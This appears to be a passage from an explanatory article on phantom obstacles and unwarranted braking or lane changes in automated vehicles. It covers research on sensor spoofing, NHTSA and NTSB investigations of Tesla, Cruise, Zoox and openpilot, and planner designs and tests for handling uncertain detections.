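Getting the stopped car moving again safely can also be difficult. A stationary car needs a much longer gap to change lane than a moving one, so it may be stuck behind a phantom until the phantom disappears or someone intervenes. Remote operators can help, but Wan and colleagues warn that this doesn't always work.

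### False data from another car

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* covers cars that share sensor data. In simulation, false positions for real vehicles caused unwarranted braking in 75 per cent of driving scenarios. In tests on existing driving datasets, they led to safety-critical behaviour such as hard braking in up to half of the scenarios.

Existing defences detected fewer than 13 per cent of the attacks. Some look for large disagreements between vehicles, such as an object that one car reports and another can't find. Others compare the shared data as a whole, which makes a small change to one object hard to notice. The researchers' own defence, which checks the individual objects that could affect the car's driving, detected 58 to 84 per cent of attacks.

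At that setting, the defence had a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. If the car ignored genuine data because of a false alarm, it could miss a warning about a real road user hidden from its own sensors.

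## What has happened on public roads

The cause of an incident is usually harder to establish on a public road than in an experiment, where researchers create the phantom obstacle and know which sensor they fooled and what the car did next. Investigators of a road incident usually start from a driver's complaint or a crash report and work back to the cause, often without the car's data. Much of the official record comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and most of it concerns braking.

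### The inquiry into braking in Teslas

On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into phantom braking in Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The opening document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), lists 354 complaints from the previous nine months and estimates that the inquiry covers 416,000 cars. Drivers said their cars braked without warning at highway speed while driver assistance was on, often several times in one journey.

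NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), dated 29 June 2026, closed an inquiry that by then covered 695,000 Tesla vehicles. The agency announced the closure on 2 July, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). In a typical complaint, the car slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, and the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no crashes or injuries, and found that the cars did not come to a complete stop or steer out of their lanes.

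The finding about lanes is limited evidence about planners, because many of the cars may have been unable to change lane by themselves. The inquiry covered Traffic Aware Cruise Control, which controls only speed, as well as Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which also steer. In the opening document, NHTSA reports that Tesla describes Autopilot as braking and steering "within its lanes". NHTSA doesn't give separate figures for each system, so we can't tell how many cars were running software that could have changed lane but braked instead.

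The cause is also uncertain. Many drivers described sunny conditions with shadows on the road, and some of the behaviour in Tesla's data was consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. It is plausible that the software mistook shadows for obstacles and no longer had radar data to check against, but NHTSA doesn't confirm this. A planner also slows the car when its target speed falls, for instance because the software has the wrong speed limit, and the driver would see an empty road in either case.

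#### Why the braking caused no known crashes

A car that loses 15 miles per hour over two seconds is braking at about 3.4 m/s², slightly below MOBIL's limit of 4 m/s² for a following driver. The extremes of NHTSA's ranges give decelerations from 1.5 m/s², which is mild, to almost 9 m/s², which is close to the tyres' limit.

The risk to the driver behind depends on how much speed the car loses. If that driver slows in the same way but one second later, the gap shrinks by the lost speed multiplied by the delay, which is 4.5 to 9 metres here. The normal driver in Kesting and colleagues' model would aim to stay about 46 metres behind at 65 miles per hour, so the gap would still be ample. But a driver only half a second behind, at about 15 metres, could hit the car after a 20-mile-per-hour drop if they looked away for two seconds.

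This fits NHTSA's conclusion that the gap between the cars and the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. NHTSA closed the inquiry because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that the closure is not a finding that no safety defect exists.

### What the complaint figures can show

The complaints rose quickly in early 2022. NHTSA (2022) gave a new total when it wrote to Tesla that May to request data.

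| Date | Complaints received by NHTSA |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 99 |
| 16 February 2022 | 354 in the opening document, 314 in the closing document |
| 4 May 2022 | 758 |
| 29 June 2026 | 1,182 |

The total more than doubled between the second and third dates, although Tesla released two software updates in that time to reduce the braking. The increase doesn't mean that the updates failed, because some drivers were probably reporting braking from months earlier. News of the inquiry reached owners during those weeks, and NHTSA notes that complaints tended to arrive around public events such as an earlier Tesla recall, the opening of the inquiry and related media coverage.

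Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 up to the closure. The decline is large enough to suggest that the problem became rarer, and the updates are a likely reason. But some drivers may have become used to the braking, stopped using the system or seen no point in complaining again. The closing document does not include the number of miles driven with driver assistance on, which is needed to separate these explanations.

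The complaints also cover only a small part of what drivers reported. Tesla's records contained 25,731 incidents, and NHTSA's combined total, without duplicates, is 25,900, or about 37 for every 1,000 cars over several years. The document also gives a count of 3,547 individual cars, but it is unclear exactly which reports that count covers. If it covers all of them, those cars had about seven reported incidents each on average, and the other 99.5 per cent had none. The true share of cars affected could be much higher, since many drivers who experience phantom braking never report it.

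### Two cars that stopped on motorways

The cars in the Tesla inquiry slowed but kept moving. In October 2025, two Teslas stopped in live motorway lanes, vehicles behind hit them, and both drivers died. The public learned only in late August 2026 that driver assistance had been on in both cars.

The first crash happened in Florida on 6 October 2025, at about 9:25 p.m. According to WKMG ClickOrlando's *Deltona man killed when big rig strikes Tesla stopped on I-4* (2025), a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 when an articulated lorry hit it from behind, although the lorry driver tried to avoid it. The impact pushed the car off the road and into the side of another lorry. The Florida Highway Patrol did not say why the car had stopped.

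The second crash happened in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, when a Ford pickup hit the back of another 2020 Model 3 on the Loop 202 freeway. In *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, Lambert (2026) notes that the first news reports did not mention driver assistance.

Electrek, the electric-vehicle news site Lambert writes for, matched both crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. US rules require carmakers to report certain crashes if driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The public versions of these reports still show the location, month, time and car model. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* says the time in the Florida report is within minutes of the time the police gave. Both reports list the system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 miles per hour.

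Tesla had redacted the parts most likely to explain the stops, classing them as confidential business information. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) lists these as the description of the crash, the software version and the field showing whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. The public can't tell whether the cars were using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

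Phantom braking is one possible cause. Electrek also suggests that the Florida driver may have had a medical emergency while the system held the car still, and says that only Tesla's data can establish the cause. A system recorded as "Verified Engaged" was on, but it may not have caused the stop. In Arizona, Tesla reported clear weather and no unusual road conditions, which makes some ordinary causes less likely but doesn't show that the software detected an obstacle.

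NHTSA counted no crashes in its braking inquiry, but the inquiry did not cover 2020 cars, so these crashes do not contradict its count. The crashes also look different from the typical complaint, in which the car slowed briefly and the driver pressed the accelerator. A brief slowdown might become a full stop if the driver does not respond, but nothing published shows that this happened in either car.

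A stopped car is much more dangerous to the traffic behind than one that briefly slows. A driver approaching at 65 miles per hour who takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 135 metres to stop. Both crashes happened at night, when it is harder to see in time that a car ahead has stopped.

### Automatic emergency braking in France

Like a planner that controls the car's speed throughout a journey, automatic emergency braking can brake for something that isn't there. Many cars with human drivers have this system, which intervenes when it predicts a collision. NHTSA excluded it from its Tesla inquiry because it works separately from driver assistance, and its interventions come with visible and audible warnings.

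Eleven drivers in France have filed a legal complaint about cars that they say stopped without warning (Topalidou, 2026, *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’*). The cars had automatic emergency braking, and one driver said their car stopped suddenly on a motorway at 100 km/h. Topalidou reported on 1 July 2026 that the Transport Ministry was investigating possible software or sensor faults.

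These are allegations, and eleven drivers' reports can't show how common the fault is. Even if the drivers are right, the events are evidence about false detections rather than about planners. A false detection can make an emergency braking system brake, but the system does not choose between stopping, passing and changing lane.

### Hard braking by driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are closer to the systems in the research, because their software chooses the path as well as the speed and no one in the car can press the accelerator. Their operators also keep records of how the cars drive, so NHTSA has evidence beyond passengers' impressions.

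NHTSA has investigated hard braking by two companies' self-driving cars. It opened an inquiry into Cruise, then owned by General Motors, in December 2022, and one into Zoox, owned by Amazon, in May 2024. It closed the Cruise inquiry with *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) and the Zoox inquiry with *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025).

| | Cruise | Zoox |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1,194 | 258 |
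| Collisions to which the cars contributed | 10 | 4 |
| People injured | 4 | 3 |
| Result | Recall and software updates | Recall and software update |

Cruise also supplied data on 7,632 hard-braking events in which its software had commanded the braking. The count includes every event above certain thresholds, whether or not the car had good reason to brake, so we can't use it to work out how often Cruise's cars braked for no reason, let alone how often they braked for phantom obstacles.

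The recall notice lists three possible causes of unexpected braking. The software could wrongly predict the path of a vehicle following closely behind, or its sensors could become less precise because that vehicle was so near. In both cases the car was reacting to a real vehicle that was close enough to hit it when it braked. The third cause is that the software "erroneously responds to a perceived risk ahead". That risk could be a phantom obstacle, but it could also be a real pedestrian whom the software wrongly expected to step into the road. NHTSA doesn't say how many of the ten collisions had each cause.

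Cruise agreed to a recall to resolve the inquiry, although it did not accept that one was needed (Insurance Journal, 2024). NHTSA closed the case after Cruise presented data showing less hard braking with the updated software.

NHTSA also reviewed incidents in which Cruise cars stopped and would not move, none of which led to a crash or an injury. It concluded that the risk depended heavily on where the car had stopped and how easily others could see it. The hazard lights switched on automatically, which made the cars easier to see. A stop for no reason is therefore not always dangerous, but the two motorway deaths show that it can be fatal in fast traffic.

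All four Zoox collisions involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes motorcyclists and cyclists. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the inquiry began after two motorcyclists were injured running into the back of Zoox cars. One of the two faults Zoox corrected arose when a cyclist was in or near an adjacent pedestrian crossing. The recall notice says the software may have wrongly expected a collision and braked too hard. Here too, the cyclist was real and the software seems to have misjudged what would happen next, so a better estimate of existence probability would not have helped.

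Waymo, another driverless taxi company, has recalled vehicles because some kept going when they should have stopped, which is nearly the opposite of phantom braking. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past signs closing a ramp. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 because some had entered closed motorway lanes and others had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

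### Crossing lane lines without a reason

The official record closest to a forced lane change comes from a second Zoox recall, in December 2025. On 26 August that year, a Zoox driverless taxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox then searched its driving data for similar events and by 5 December had found 62 cases in which a car had crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near a junction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). None led to a collision. The recall covered 332 vehicles, and Zoox had updated the software in all those on public roads by 19 December.

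Zoox gives several causes for the crossings, including "mislabeled double parked vehicles", unexpected changes of route and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking a junction. Mislabelling could cause an unnecessary crossing if, for example, the software classified a car waiting in traffic as parked and went around it. Zoox doesn't explain the labelling error in detail in the recall report or say how many of the 62 crossings it caused.

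This shows that a wrong entry in a planner's data can make a driverless car cross a lane line on a public road. It does not confirm that a phantom obstacle can do the same, because the double-parked vehicles were real. The other two causes did not depend on a false detection. Neither this report nor NHTSA's closing documents on Tesla, Cruise and Zoox describe a confirmed lane change caused by an obstacle that wasn't there.

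Such a lane change would be easy to miss. If it ended without a crash, there might be no crash report, and a passenger might assume that the car had a good reason to move over. Zoox found most of its cases by going through its own data, which a company can do only if it can recognise an unnecessary manoeuvre. To identify a phantom obstacle, someone would also have to compare the planner's list of objects with the raw sensor data from that moment. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred.

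The same documents contain no case of braking or lane crossing attributed to deliberate deception. The published cases in which a deliberate phantom slowed or stopped a real car, such as the false wall made by Sato and colleagues, were researchers' own tests. Complaints and redacted crash reports would be unlikely to reveal an attack on a public road, because the driver would see only a car braking for no apparent reason.

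## Planning when an obstacle may not exist

A developer could prevent most phantom braking by making the planner ignore every doubtful object. Some of those objects are real, though, and the car would hit them. The simplest way to set out this trade-off is to compare expected costs. Suppose hard braking costs C_brake whether or not the object exists, hitting a real object costs C_hit, and the existence probability is p. A planner that can only brake hard or carry on should brake when

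p × C_hit > C_brake

which means when p is greater than C_brake / C_hit. If hitting a pedestrian is a thousand times as bad as braking hard, the car should brake at any probability above 0.1 per cent. If hitting a traffic cone is only twice as bad, it should brake above 50 per cent. These ratios are invented, but they show why a cautious planner brakes for almost anything that might be a person. A vehicle close behind makes braking more costly and so raises the threshold.

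### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's self-driving software once dealt with possible false alarms by waiting. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the company's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
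|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected the woman by radar and classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | About 45 | Switched between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Classed her as a bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Classed her as "other", partly in the lane, and planned to pass on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Classed her as a bicycle fully in the car's path and began a one-second delay |
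| 0.2 | 40.5 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Handed over control when the operator steered |

Uber called the delay "action suppression". It applied in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the software held off braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

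The human operator was supposed to step in, but the software gave no alert when the delay began, and the operator had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision. It would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

Based on the speeds in the timeline, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 17 miles per hour. But the software also limited how fast braking could build up, so removing only the delay would have cut the impact speed to between 30 and 35 miles per hour.

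The software lost more time earlier. When it first classed the woman as a bicycle, she was about 50 metres away, and steady braking at 5 m/s² would have stopped the car in 40 metres. It didn't brake because it had not detected that she was crossing the road. Each time her class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and it predicted that anything classed as "other" would stay where it was.

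The car's sensors had been tracking something for more than five seconds, so the doubt was mostly about what the object was and where it was going. A good estimate of the probability that the object existed would not have settled either question, but it could have justified slowing down early, because the object was almost certainly there. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only reduce the force of a crash.

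### Cars that did not brake for stopped vehicles

In June 2026, NHTSA closed its inquiry into Teslas that braked for no visible reason. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that on 21 September the agency opened an inquiry into cars that had apparently failed to brake for real vehicles. These cars used openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that runs on a device owners can add to their cars. The inquiry covers an estimated 30,000 devices made by comma.ai. In five crashes, cars with these devices hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Three people died in two of the crashes, and four of the five injured another 11.

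NHTSA has confirmed that openpilot was on in several of the crashes. The agency's early view is that the software "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". Failing to detect a parked police car would be a perception problem, while detecting it but braking too little would be a planning problem. Nothing published so far shows that openpilot treated any of the vehicles as false alarms.

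Some owners also run altered versions of the software. One of the fatal crashes, in Louisiana in February 2026, involved a Toyota running a third-party version called FrogPilot, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The Toyota hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, and two of the Toyota's back-seat passengers died.

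According to the same article, comma.ai warns customers about stationary vehicles in the lane, and openpilot limits its braking by design. A limit like this reduces the harm a phantom obstacle can do, since the car can only slow moderately for it, but it also lengthens the stopping distance for a real obstacle. At 65 miles per hour, a car needs about 140 metres to stop when braking at 3 m/s² and about 53 metres at 8 m/s².

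Some systems react to stationary objects only below a set speed. After a crash between a Volkswagen and a Nissan, NHTSA concluded that the Volkswagen's system would not have warned the driver or braked, because the car was travelling above that speed. Such a cut-off prevents hard braking on a motorway when the software mistakes a bridge or sign for a vehicle, but it also removes protection at the speeds where a real collision does the most damage.

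The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in 2024 in which Fords hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles per hour, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. The NTSB found that both drivers had failed to watch the road properly, and that the cars' collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle approaching a stationary vehicle at motorway speed at night.

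### A planner that keeps both possibilities open

Taş and Stiller's 2020 planner commits the car only to the next short stretch of driving and decides the rest after the sensors have supplied more data. This means the car does not have to choose immediately between ignoring a possible obstacle and braking hard for it.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second when the detector reports a stopped vehicle 60 metres ahead, with an existence probability of 20 per cent. The planner then works as follows:

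1. It keeps the first short stretch of the previous plan, because the car will drive that stretch while the computer is still working.
2. It adds a shared stretch, which the car will drive before the next plan is ready.
3. From the end of the shared stretch, it plans two continuations. Continuation A carries on as if the road were clear, and continuation B treats the vehicle as real.
4. Throughout the shared stretch, it makes sure that the car could still brake to a full stop before reaching the vehicle.

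The planner calculates the shared stretch and both continuations together by minimising a combined cost:

J = w_A J_A + w_B J_B

J_A is the cost of the shared stretch followed by continuation A, and J_B is the cost of the same stretch followed by continuation B. Both include penalties for abrupt changes in acceleration. Because the shared stretch counts towards both costs, the best shared stretch is a compromise between A and B, and the weights determine which one it favours.

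Suppose, in a simplified case, that the best braking during the shared stretch is zero for A and 3 m/s² for B, and that each cost grows with the square of the difference from its best value. If the weights add up to one, the best shared braking is 3 × w_B. With a weight of 0.2 on the object being real, the car brakes at 0.6 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice. If the object disappears from the planner's list after half a second, the car will have slowed by only 0.3 m/s. With a weight of 0.9, the car brakes at 2.7 m/s².

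#### The printed weights

The weights combine the existence probability p with the detector's rates of true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). Taş and Stiller print them as:

w_A = (1 − p) TN + p FP

w_B = p TP + (1 − p) FN

FP and FN appear to be swapped. A false positive can happen only when there is no object, so FP should be paired with (1 − p). A false negative can happen only when there is an object, so FN should be paired with p. On the usual definitions, TP and FN add up to one, as do TN and FP, so the corrected weights always add up to one, while the printed ones generally don't.

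For example, if p = 0.2 and the detector finds 95 per cent of real objects but reports an object in 10 per cent of empty scenes, the printed formulas give w_A = 0.74 and w_B = 0.23, and the corrected ones give 0.73 and 0.27. In the simplified case, the printed weights would make the car brake at about 0.7 m/s² instead of 0.8. The error makes little difference with a detector this good, and with a perfect one both versions give w_B = p.

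Even after the correction, w_B is the chance that the detector will report an object, which is not quite the chance that the object exists. With this detector, continuation B would still have a weight of 0.1 if p were zero.

#### The full stop in reserve

The reserved stop does not depend on the existence probability. It follows the idea in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety that a car must always have a safe way out, which Taş and Stiller take to mean full braking on urban roads. They write the condition as

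o⁻ − s_stop ≥ 0

where o⁻ is the nearest position the object could plausibly have, and s_stop is the point where the car would come to rest if it braked fully. The condition has to hold at every step of the shared stretch.

Because of this, the planner helps least with sudden, close phantoms, which provoke the hardest braking. At 15 metres per second, full braking at 8 m/s² takes 14 metres, and a shared stretch of half a second adds another 7.5 metres. An object reported 60 metres ahead leaves plenty of room for a gentle response. If it first appears less than about 22 metres ahead, the car has to brake fully, even if the probability that the object exists is only 1 per cent.

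It also depends on the doubt clearing up in time. If a phantom stays on the list at 20 per cent probability, the planner will repeat its compromise every cycle as the car gets closer, until the car has to make the stop it held in reserve. A lasting false wall like the one made by Sato and colleagues would still stop the car.

The approach looks more promising for preventing needless lane changes. A conventional planner may start moving over as soon as the lane change scores better than staying. When both continuations share an opening stretch, the car can slow slightly and wait before committing, and many phantoms would be gone by then. This is an inference from the design, since the paper reports no road or simulation experiments. Planning both continuations at once roughly doubles the number of values the computer has to optimise.

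### Checks before the planner

Taş and Stiller note that developers can also deal with phantoms before planning, either during sensor fusion or in a separate module that checks each object's plausibility. A planner that uses existence probabilities needs such checks anyway, because the accuracy of those probabilities limits how well it can respond.

#### Agreement between sensors

Requiring two sensors to agree removes many phantoms but also discards some real obstacles. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor misses 2 per cent of real obstacles and reports a phantom in 1 per cent of empty scenes, and that their errors are unrelated.

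| Rule for accepting an object | Real obstacles missed | Empty scenes with a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| One of two sensors reports it | 0.04% | 2% |
| Both of two sensors report it | 4% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors report it | 0.12% | 0.03% |

Adding a third kind of sensor improves the trade-off considerably, which is a good argument for carrying three. But the figures are optimistic, because sensors often fail together. Heavy rain can affect both cameras and lidar, and a dark object at night may be hard for either to detect.

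A rule that requires two sensors to agree is safer if they only have to agree that something occupies the space, not on what it is. In Tempe, radar and lidar both detected the woman, but the software classed her as a vehicle from the radar data and as "other" from the first lidar data. A rule that required the same class from both would have rejected the detection at that moment.

#### Physical and behavioural plausibility

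A real object can't be in the same place as another vehicle or jump ten metres between frames. A solid object also blocks laser pulses, so lidar returns from directly behind a detected object suggest that it may not be there. A plausibility module can lower the existence probability of an object that fails tests like these, which is less risky than deleting it.

Other drivers' behaviour also provides evidence of whether an obstacle exists. *Conquering Ghosts* (Jin, Han and Wang, 2022) starts from the idea that real vehicles, unlike phantoms, respond to their neighbours. If several cars drive straight through the place where the detector reports a stopped van, the van is probably not there. The researchers' neural network learned to assess how well each detected vehicle fitted the surrounding traffic, and a driving network used that assessment to choose steering, acceleration and braking.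 They report that the method worked in simulation.

One advantage is that the network does not rely on the detector's confidence score, which an attacker can raise. But when a stationary phantom appears on an empty road, the network has no other vehicles to compare it with. A real driver who has fallen ill or lost control may also behave unlike the surrounding traffic, and a system that treated the detection of that car as unreliable could ignore the car when it is most dangerous.

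Jin and colleagues also count real vehicles detected in the wrong place as "ghosts", and those are not safe to ignore.

#### Checking that a radar signal is genuine

The Buffalo team proposed two ways for a radar to recognise deliberate deception. In the first, the radar varies its signal unpredictably and checks whether the returning signal has the same variations. In the team's experiment, this stopped the false obstacle from standing out as a distinct object in the radar data.

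The second is a statistical test. The researchers trained a program on 3,000 genuine signals to recognise ones that looked different, then tested it on 3,000 false signals of their own. *Who is in Control?* gives a detection accuracy of 98.9 per cent. All the test signals were false, so this figure doesn't show how often the program would mistake a genuine signal for a false one.

That missing figure matters because even a low error rate could produce frequent false alarms on the road. If a radar delivered ten frames a second and the test wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of them, it would raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds. Deliberate deception is rare, so nearly every alarm would be false. If the car ignored the radar after an alarm, it could miss a real obstacle, and if it stopped, the alarm would have caused a forced manoeuvre. The car could wait for several alarms in a row before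 acting, but that would give a deceptive signal more time to affect the planner.

Neither method is likely to catch ordinary radar ghosts, which come from the car's own signal, as mirror phantoms do in lidar. Developers would need to use these checks alongside the tracking, fusion and plausibility tests. The Buffalo team did not test whether the checks improved Apollo's driving decisions.

### What learned planners do with doubtful objects

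A planner trained on recorded driving can learn from examples when to trust a detection, without a written rule about existence probability. *Driving Through Ghosts* (Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues, 2020) tested this in the CARLA simulator.

The researchers wanted a network to imitate an expert driver that always knew where the real objects were. Phantoms make this difficult because the expert ignores them. The detector may report a car ahead in one recording, where the expert brakes, and a similar car in another, where the expert drives straight on because nothing is there. If the two scenes look identical to the network, it has no basis for choosing whether to brake.

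To address this, the researchers added the detector's confidence to the network's input. The network receives a map of the scene from above, on which objects with higher confidence scores appear more strongly. It can then learn that the expert stops for strong objects and often ignores faint ones. The researchers trained this network on scenes with phantoms and another with the same structure on scenes without errors, then drove both through a different simulated town.

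| Network and conditions | Average speed (m/s) | Average jerk (m/s³) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without errors, no phantoms | 4.2 | 20.5 | 0% |
| Trained without errors, phantoms added | 3.2 | 24.1 | 0% |
| The same, with low-confidence detections removed | 4.0 | 20.6 | 5% |
| Trained with phantoms and confidence scores, phantoms added | 4.2 | 20.4 | 5% |

The phantoms cut the unprepared network's speed by almost a quarter and made its driving jerkier, but caused no collisions. Both remedies restored most or all of the speed, but both had a collision rate of 5 per cent. This is the same trade-off as in a hand-written planner. The difference in collisions may come from only a few runs, so the exact rate may not be reliable. Still, Bühler and colleagues describe their approach as safe, and these figures don't fully support that.

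Deleting low-confidence detections worked nearly as well as the more elaborate method. The phantoms were also easy to identify, because they typically lasted two or three frames and the researchers drew their confidence scores from a lower range than those of real objects. Either network would treat a phantom with a high score as a real car. Jin and colleagues make this criticism, so their own method uses behaviour instead.

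These results don't apply directly to current end-to-end systems. Bühler and colleagues' network took a list of detected objects as input, so the team could add phantoms to it, as one could with Autoware's Diffusion Planner. An end-to-end system that works straight from sensor data may have no such list. To test it, researchers have to change the images or lidar data and watch where the car goes. If the car then brakes or swerves, they may not be able to tell whether the system responded to a phantom or to something else about the altered data. Such a system may also have no existence probability for engineers to lower and no reserved stop for them to check, unless they add these separately.

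### Scoring an error by its effect on the plan

Developers need to know which detection errors matter before they can decide which ones to reduce. Standard scores measure how many real objects a detector finds, how many it reports that do not exist and how accurately it places them. Most give an error the same weight wherever it occurs, so a phantom obstacle behind the car can lower the score as much as one directly in front.

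One alternative is to measure how much a perception error changes the planned path. Li and Yang (2023) argue in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* that this can be misleading. In one of their examples, a falsely detected cone makes the car take a long but harmless detour. In another, an error shifts the path only slightly, but the car hits a real cone. This measure would rate the first error as worse. In a third example, the car passes between two false cones without changing its path, although they increase the risk the planner assigns to that path.

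Li and Yang instead measure how an error changes the planner's preference between actions. In their example, a car two metres wide is on a road six metres wide, with a cone somewhere on a line across the road. Hitting the cone has a value of −10, stopping hard −5, and driving past safely zero. The planner chooses the action with the highest expected value.

| Position of the cone | Value of driving on | Value of stopping | Choice |
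|---|---|---|---|
| True position, at the edge of the road | 0 | −5 | Drive on |
| Reported position, in the car's path | −10 | −5 | Stop |

The error makes the car stop when it would otherwise have driven on. If the planner also used a probability p that the reported cone exists, driving on would be worth −10p, and the car would stop only if p were greater than 0.5. This equals the threshold C_brake / C_hit when hitting the object is only twice as bad as braking.

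Li and Yang then divide an error into a part that changes the comparison between two actions and a part that doesn't. They treat the error and the difference between the actions' values as vectors, and the first part is the component of the error that lies along the difference. In the cone example, this part accounts for a third of the error's squared size. Moving the false cone to another spot in the car's path would change the detector's position error but not the comparison.

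This kind of score is useful for studying forced manoeuvres because it can show that a phantom brought the planner close to a lane change even if the car stayed in its lane. It requires a planner with an explicit formula for value or cost, which many learned planners lack. Errors in the planner also affect the score. For example, if the formula underestimates the danger of changing lane in front of a fast vehicle, the score will understate the seriousness of a phantom that causes such a lane change.

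#### When a good detector score hides a dangerous error

A high average score can also hide a few errors that cause crashes. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for such errors in CARLA, using two planners and five driving scenarios. One planner could overtake and turn at junctions, while the other followed a fixed path and controlled only the car's speed.

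The search first hid one vehicle from the planner completely to test whether this caused a collision. It then found roughly the shortest time the vehicle could be hidden and still cause one. Finally, it restored detections at random, with small errors in position and direction, and kept each change that raised the detector's score as long as the car still crashed.

For both planners, the researchers found detection errors that led to planning failures even though the detector still scored very highly on standard measures. Similar errors usually did no harm, so random testing would tend to miss the harmful ones. These results undermine the assumption that a good enough detector score makes the planner safe. They don't show that a phantom can cause a crash while the score stays high, because the search hid and misplaced real vehicles but did not add phantoms.

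Sadeghi and colleagues also used a score that penalises the longest unbroken period in which the detector misses a vehicle, because a tracker can bridge short gaps. Developers could score phantoms in a similar way. Twenty false frames in a row are far more likely to make the car brake or change lane than twenty scattered over an hour, but a simple count of false detections is the same for both.

### Testing for both kinds of error

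The NTSB says a recently issued US federal safety standard covers situations like those in the two Ford crashes. Tests in which a car must brake for a stationary vehicle need to be paired with false-reaction tests, because a car that braked for everything would pass the braking tests. In a false-reaction test, the car drives past or between harmless objects and fails if it brakes. Li and Yang's scene with a cone on either side of the car's path could be used for this if the cones were real.

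Testing for needless steering takes more preparation. If the neighbouring lane is missing or blocked, a planner that would otherwise swerve for a phantom obstacle will brake instead, and the tester will learn nothing about lane changes. The test needs an open lane first, and then a vehicle approaching from behind in that lane, to show whether the gap check still works when the planner responds to a phantom.

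A track test can cover only triggers that someone has thought of. To estimate how often phantoms cause forced manoeuvres in ordinary driving, a company needs to drive many miles. If a car covers n miles without an event, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate is about 3/n per mile. Showing that phantom braking happens less than once in 10,000 miles therefore takes about 30,000 miles without an instance, and the company may have to start again after updating the detector or planner. Replaying recorded drives through the new software costs much less, but from the point where the software would have braked or changed lane, the recording no longer shows what the car's sensors would have detected.
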